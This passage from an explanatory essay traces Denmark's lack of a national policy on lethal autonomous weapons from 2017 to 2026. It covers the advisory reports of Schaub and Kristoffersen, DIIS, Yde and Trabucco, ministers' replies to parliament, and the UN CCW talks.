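An adviser has good reasons to recommend only a process. Elected politicians have to answer for decisions about what force Denmark may use, and a university centre that advises several parties would have had trouble speaking for all of them. The technology was also hard to define, so it makes sense to sort out the categories before deciding what to prohibit. A government that adopted Britain's demanding definition could forbid autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it owned, while one that adopted a broad definition might accidentally forbid its own mines.

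Such a process produced a real position in the Netherlands, where the government asked two advisory councils for a report and based its national policy on the result. The government would assess weapons that attack targets matching preset criteria case by case, but it rejects self-learning weapons beyond human control. It said it opposed a moratorium on developing these self-learning weapons because most of the underlying technology comes from civilian work and it doubted that a moratorium would be effective.

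Schaub and Kristoffersen's recommendation leaves open whether Denmark should rule out any weapon, even one that selects people as targets and that nobody can stop. Denmark had ruled out weapons before, and its military manual lists anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as prohibited. DIIS's *Four reasons why Denmark should speak up about lethal autonomous weapons*, by contrast, calls regulation necessary and urges Denmark to help shape it at the UN.

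Using a defence planning process could also influence the answer. Planners usually consider what the armed forces need and what it will cost. They may be less well placed to judge whether a machine should ever decide to kill someone, a question that better testing would not settle. The recommendation includes "matters of principle", so the process could involve lawyers, ethicists and members of parliament, but the published summary does not require this. Danish officials could follow the recommendation fully without limiting any weapon.

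## How was the report received, and what has Denmark done since?

The record of the report's reception is thin, consisting mainly of two articles in *Ingeniøren*, a Danish weekly for engineers, and a briefing for officials. Steffen McGhie wrote both articles, which appeared on 24 February 2017, the day the report came out. The Centre for Military Studies lists them on its page for the report. The first headline translates as "New report: Denmark lacks a policy on autonomous weapons", and the second as "Hjort: Danish policy on combat robots must wait". Hjort was Claus Hjort Frederiksen, the defence minister.

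It isn't clear from the headline why the policy had to wait. That autumn's defence negotiations may have been one reason, but this is a guess. Schaub and Kristoffersen had asked for a planning process to prepare a policy, rather than for the policy itself, so the minister could have started that process while putting off the policy.

Schaub presented the report to officials at the Ministry of Defence on 14 March, according to the Centre for Military Studies. No public response from the ministry is known. Two years later, the Centre gave the ministry and the parties to the defence agreement a background paper on new military technology, in which Schaub (2019) covered artificial intelligence alongside hypersonic propulsion, quantum computing and synthetic biology.

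The Danish military may not have seen the matter as urgent. In the Danish Board of Technology's *Killer robots*, written after Elon Musk and other developers sent the UN an open letter in 2017, Katrine Nørgaard, an anthropologist at the Danish Defence Academy, described the military as "quite sceptical" of killer robots and considered the popular image of a Terminator acting alone on the battlefield far from reality. Someone with that image in mind could reasonably put off making policy, but Schaub and Kristoffersen were writing about weapons that Denmark already owned.

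### The case for a ban

Two days after Schaub's briefing, the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), a public research institute, published very different advice. In *Killer Robots*, Lang and Schott (2017) urged the Danish government to support an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, a moratorium, or similarly strict regulation. They also wanted it to encourage technology companies to adopt strict ethical rules for their research.

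Lang and Schott describe a dispute between two scientists, Noel Sharkey and Ronald Arkin. Sharkey argues that nobody can program a computer with a definition of a civilian, and that no robot can judge whether a military advantage justifies the expected civilian deaths. Arkin argues that fear, anger and exhaustion have caused some of the worst atrocities in war, and that a robot doesn't need to think like a person as long as it behaves at least as ethically as a soldier would in similar circumstances.

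Lang and Schott's own argument depends less on what robots can do. As war speeds up, people increasingly only supervise the machines and hold a veto, and Lang and Schott think these supervisors could come to trust the machines more and overrule them less. The power to decide would then pass to the weapons without anyone having ordered it. They also worry that autonomous weapons would give the few people still in charge immense firepower when war has become too fast and complex for human judgement to follow.

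Lang and Schott criticize the question of whether people will be in, on or out of the loop, although they don't mention Schaub and Kristoffersen's report. They point out that supporters of autonomous weapons do not openly propose to take people out of the loop. They also argue that talk of future robots draws attention away from how far dependence on technology has already pushed people out. That second objection is less damaging to Schaub and Kristoffersen than it sounds, because they started from existing weapons.

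The two sets of advice conflict mainly over what Denmark should do first. Schaub and Kristoffersen wanted a planning process to clarify the principles, while Lang and Schott had already decided on the most important one and wanted the government to act on it at the UN. But the government could have followed both. The planning process could have led Denmark to support a ban, and even under a ban Denmark would have needed rules for its missiles and other weapons that perform some functions unaided.

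Lang and Schott admit that a ban probably wouldn't stop the technology completely, but they expect it to slow development and stigmatise the weapons. They also believe that prohibitions influence even states that refuse to join them. This is one of the weaker parts of their argument, because they don't give an example of it happening.

### The meeting Denmark missed

Norway, Sweden and Finland attended the first formal UN meeting on autonomous weapons in November 2017. Denmark did not, which drew some criticism at home. DIIS (2018) lists two Danish news stories from early December that its researchers contributed to. One headline translates as "Denmark criticised for dropping meeting on killer robots".

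In March 2018 DIIS gave a financial reason for Denmark to attend. Denmark had not helped pay for the 2017 meeting, but from 2018 the UN would require it to contribute even if it sent no one, which DIIS called "payment without representation". DIIS also argued that Danish forces would eventually face autonomous weapons, so Denmark had an interest in the rules even if it never bought any. Small states could have some influence in Geneva, where Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland had used the first meeting to raise ethical questions about human decisions and dignity.

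This advice is easier to reconcile with Schaub and Kristoffersen's than the call for a ban is. DIIS left open whether Denmark should acquire autonomous weapons. It also wanted countries to strengthen their weapons reviews, and a Danish planning process could have helped with that. Planning would also have helped Denmark's diplomats, who would have had little to add to the general principles of 2015 without a national view on how much human control to require.

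DIIS's February 2018 brief, *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, reports that definitions took up most of the November meeting. Some definitions depend on a person's place in the loop, while others, including Britain's, grade whole systems by capability. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross focused on which tasks a weapon performs without a person, especially selecting and attacking targets.

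DIIS preferred to look at the tasks weapons perform rather than grade whole systems. It objected that such grading focuses the debate on the distant future, because fully autonomous systems do not yet exist, and leaves out weapons already in use. This objection only partly applies to Schaub and Kristoffersen. They also graded weapons by sophistication, but they counted simpler weapons as part of the problem and cared most about control over the same functions that DIIS wanted states to regulate.

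DIIS also stressed that it matters where a weapon operates. Engineers can design an autonomous weapon for airspace or certain underwater areas, where conditions are fairly predictable, but cities are much harder. Most governments at the meeting imagined that people would adjust the balance between human and machine as needed. DIIS thought "creeping autonomy" was more realistic, in which the line between human and machine action gradually blurs.

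### Yde's study of weapons reviews

The parties to the 2018–2023 defence agreement asked for more attention to the legal problems of drones and high-technology weapons, among other subjects. As part of the response, the University of Copenhagen's law faculty and the Centre for Military Studies set up the research project InterMil. In *Autonome våbensystemer i danske våbenscreeninger*, written for this project, Yde (2021) studied whether Denmark's weapons reviews could cope with autonomous weapons.

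Denmark's defence acquisition agency is responsible for the reviews and assembles a team for each one, as Yde explains in *Autonome våbensystemer og kunstig intelligens i danske våbenscreeninger*, a short memo on the study. This may work for conventional weapons, but autonomous ones require specialist knowledge that can easily be lost when the team breaks up. Yde recommended a more lasting arrangement and a special procedure for autonomous weapons. According to the University of Copenhagen's English summary, Denmark should also develop and keep specialised staff.

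Yde also wanted reviewers to examine how far people can control a weapon's choice of targets and its attacks, not only whether it can spare civilians. Reviewers can look up which weapons a treaty prohibits, but they can't judge whether a weapon allows enough human control without knowing how much Denmark requires. Because no policy sets that requirement, a team reviewing a single purchase might have to choose its own standard, and the next team could choose a different one.

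Yde expected testing to become the greatest difficulty. Experts generally agree that they can judge a complex autonomous weapon only by watching it in conditions like those it will operate in, but they don't agree on how to run the tests, which standards to use or how much testing is enough. Yde therefore advised Denmark, as a small state with limited resources, to work with other countries, for example through NATO's Science and Technology Organization, and to coordinate its testing with the defence industry.

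Outside the ministry, some Danes were already describing autonomous weapons as a present concern. Llambías, Vestergaard and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Ctrl + Alt = Dilemma?*, a January brief from a Danish association concerned with NATO, that Chinese Blowfish A3 helicopter drones were on their way to the Middle East and could operate autonomously in lethal swarms. Denmark had told the UN in 2015 that it believed nobody had deployed lethal autonomous weapons. That belief was becoming harder to rely on, whether or not the Blowfish met every definition of such a weapon.

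### Still no policy in 2023

In May 2023 the Centre for Military Studies published a report by Lena Trabucco on the legal problems of acquiring autonomous weapons. Her first recommendation to Denmark was to formulate a policy. This was more direct than the Centre's advice in 2017, when Schaub and Kristoffersen asked decision-makers only to consider a process for making one.

The comparison with other countries had also changed. Schaub and Kristoffersen had grouped Denmark with most other advanced democracies, while Trabucco contrasted its silence with the position of its core allies. These are different groups of countries, so Denmark had not necessarily fallen behind, but it could no longer excuse its silence so easily by pointing to those allies.

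Trabucco was more specific than Schaub and Kristoffersen about what could go wrong. People may be unable to see how an AI system reached its result or to predict what it will do, and biased data can distort its judgements. Each problem can make it harder to obey the rules that protect civilians. Trabucco also examined how the law might divide responsibility between the state, individuals and companies. Campaigners might sue a civilian technology firm over its part in a weapon, which could discourage other firms from working with the armed forces. The remaining recommendations to Denmark covered coordination between agencies, changes to how it tests and evaluates weapons during procurement, joint acquisition and protection against such lawsuits.

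Danish experts did not all use the same definition. Yde used the common one, based on selecting and engaging targets. *Folkeretten og dødbringende autonome våbensystemer*, the Center for Militære Studier's Danish memo on Trabucco's report, describes systems that can react without human intervention or supervision. A ship's gun that fires by itself while an officer watches clearly meets Yde's definition, but it may meet the memo's only if it could also work with nobody watching. Denmark would have to settle this before it could specify which weapons a policy covered.

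### What ministers have told parliament

The government explained its diplomatic position later in 2023. Twenty AI researchers had written to the foreign minister about autonomous weapons in April, and in September Christian Friis Bach, a member of parliament, asked whether the minister would lead efforts toward a binding UN treaty. Friis Bach wanted the treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

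In *URU alm. del*, the foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen (2023), replied that Denmark was taking an active part in the CCW talks. Along with ten other European countries, including Germany, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Finland, Denmark supported a two-step approach. States would first declare that lethal autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law are prohibited. They would then agree on the need to regulate the rest.

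Denmark had moved well beyond its absence in 2017, but its position was more cautious than Friis Bach's proposal. The first step would mostly confirm existing law, which already forbids armed forces to use weapons that cannot comply with it. Friis Bach's ban would have covered weapons whose targets are not chosen by a person, even if they could be used lawfully. Rasmussen also didn't promise to lead work towards a treaty, and the reply doesn't mention human control, which Denmark had called for in 2015.

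This diplomatic position is consistent with Trabucco's finding that Denmark had no policy for using autonomous weapons. It addresses what international law should forbid, but does not specify which lawful weapons Denmark would buy or how its officers would use them.

When parliament's defence committee asked in May 2024 about the prospects for AI in the armed forces, the defence minister mainly described its benefits. Troels Lund Poulsen (2024) wrote in *Spørgsmål nr. 141* that image recognition could identify enemy units faster from satellite and drone pictures, and that AI could help plan the replacement of spare parts and detect financial waste. He wanted to discuss AI in the coming defence negotiations but did not address autonomous weapons. Yet software that identifies enemy units helps to find targets, even if a person makes every later decision.

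Carsten Bach of the Liberal Alliance party asked a more pointed question on 6 May 2025. In Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 306* (2025), he asked Poulsen to explain any formal or informal rules on keeping a human in the loop when weapons fire. He also asked how the acquisition agency and the Defence Command applied those rules when they bought equipment or developed new doctrine from experience in Ukraine. He asked particularly about AI-driven target selection and autonomous firing by the army's combat units and armoured vehicles. In a companion question, Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 307* (2025), Bach asked how the Baltic states, Finland, Sweden and Poland handled the same matters.

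Bach's question used the phrase "human-in-the-loop machine learning", which usually refers to people helping to train or correct a model, but the rest of the question was clearly about weapons. A full answer would have covered much of what Schaub and Kristoffersen had wanted Denmark to work out eight years earlier.

Poulsen (2025) replied in *FOU Alm.del* on 2 June that the ministry had been unable to answer in time and expected to do so by the end of the month. No final answer has come to light. Parliament's page listed the question as "not answered", but that status may predate a later reply. The delay suggests that the ministry had no public policy ready to send to parliament, though it may still have internal rules, since armed forces often have instructions that they do not publish. Neither Rasmussen nor Poulsen mentioned the 2017 report in these three replies.

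In another reply from the 2024–25 parliamentary session (*FOU Alm.del*), Poulsen described a drone centre that would provide a coordinated, strategic framework for developing and testing drones and working out what the armed forces need. This resembles part of the planning that Schaub and Kristoffersen proposed. But Poulsen presented the centre as a way to develop useful equipment with companies and researchers, which is a different task from deciding how much control people must keep.

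By then the Centre for Military Studies was writing about military AI more widely. Its 2025 publications included Trabucco and Larsen's study of AI in command systems and Jacobsen's discussion, in *Militær AI*, of American experience and Danish opportunities. In a memo on drones and the war in Ukraine, the centre warned that expectations of autonomous drones were too high for the time being and advised states not to join the hype. It considered moral and legal commitments on military AI just as important. On that view, Denmark could take its time over buying autonomous drones but would still need to decide what rules to accept.

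### The UN talks in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025 the talks had produced draft rules, and 42 states declared them ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The 42 included France and Germany, which had been in Denmark's group in 2023, but that alone doesn't show that Denmark joined the declaration. Article 36 warned at the time that Russia, the United States or another country might well veto the move to negotiations.

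A year later, on 5 September 2026, the convention's 128 member states agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Netherlands oversaw the discussions. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. It was progress, since definitions had taken up most of the first formal meeting nine years earlier. Campaigners still criticised leading countries for moving too slowly.

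The members then met in Geneva in November for a review conference that could have opened treaty negotiations. Midway through, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, and Ziegler (2026) described the outcome as only a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the members will keep talking until 2028.

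The result exposed a weakness in the approach Rasmussen had described. Denmark wanted to keep the talks in the CCW because rules agreed there would have the broadest support, but the CCW's consensus rule allowed Russia to block a treaty that many other states wanted. Denmark could support negotiations elsewhere, but that would leave some of the main military powers outside any agreement.

Rasmussen's reply of October 2023 appears to be the latest detailed public statement of Denmark's position, and no comprehensive national policy is publicly known as of the end of 2026. Until the UN talks produce a binding agreement, Danish purchases such as the Naval Strike Missile are limited by existing law, Denmark's own weapons reviews and any internal ministry rules on human control.
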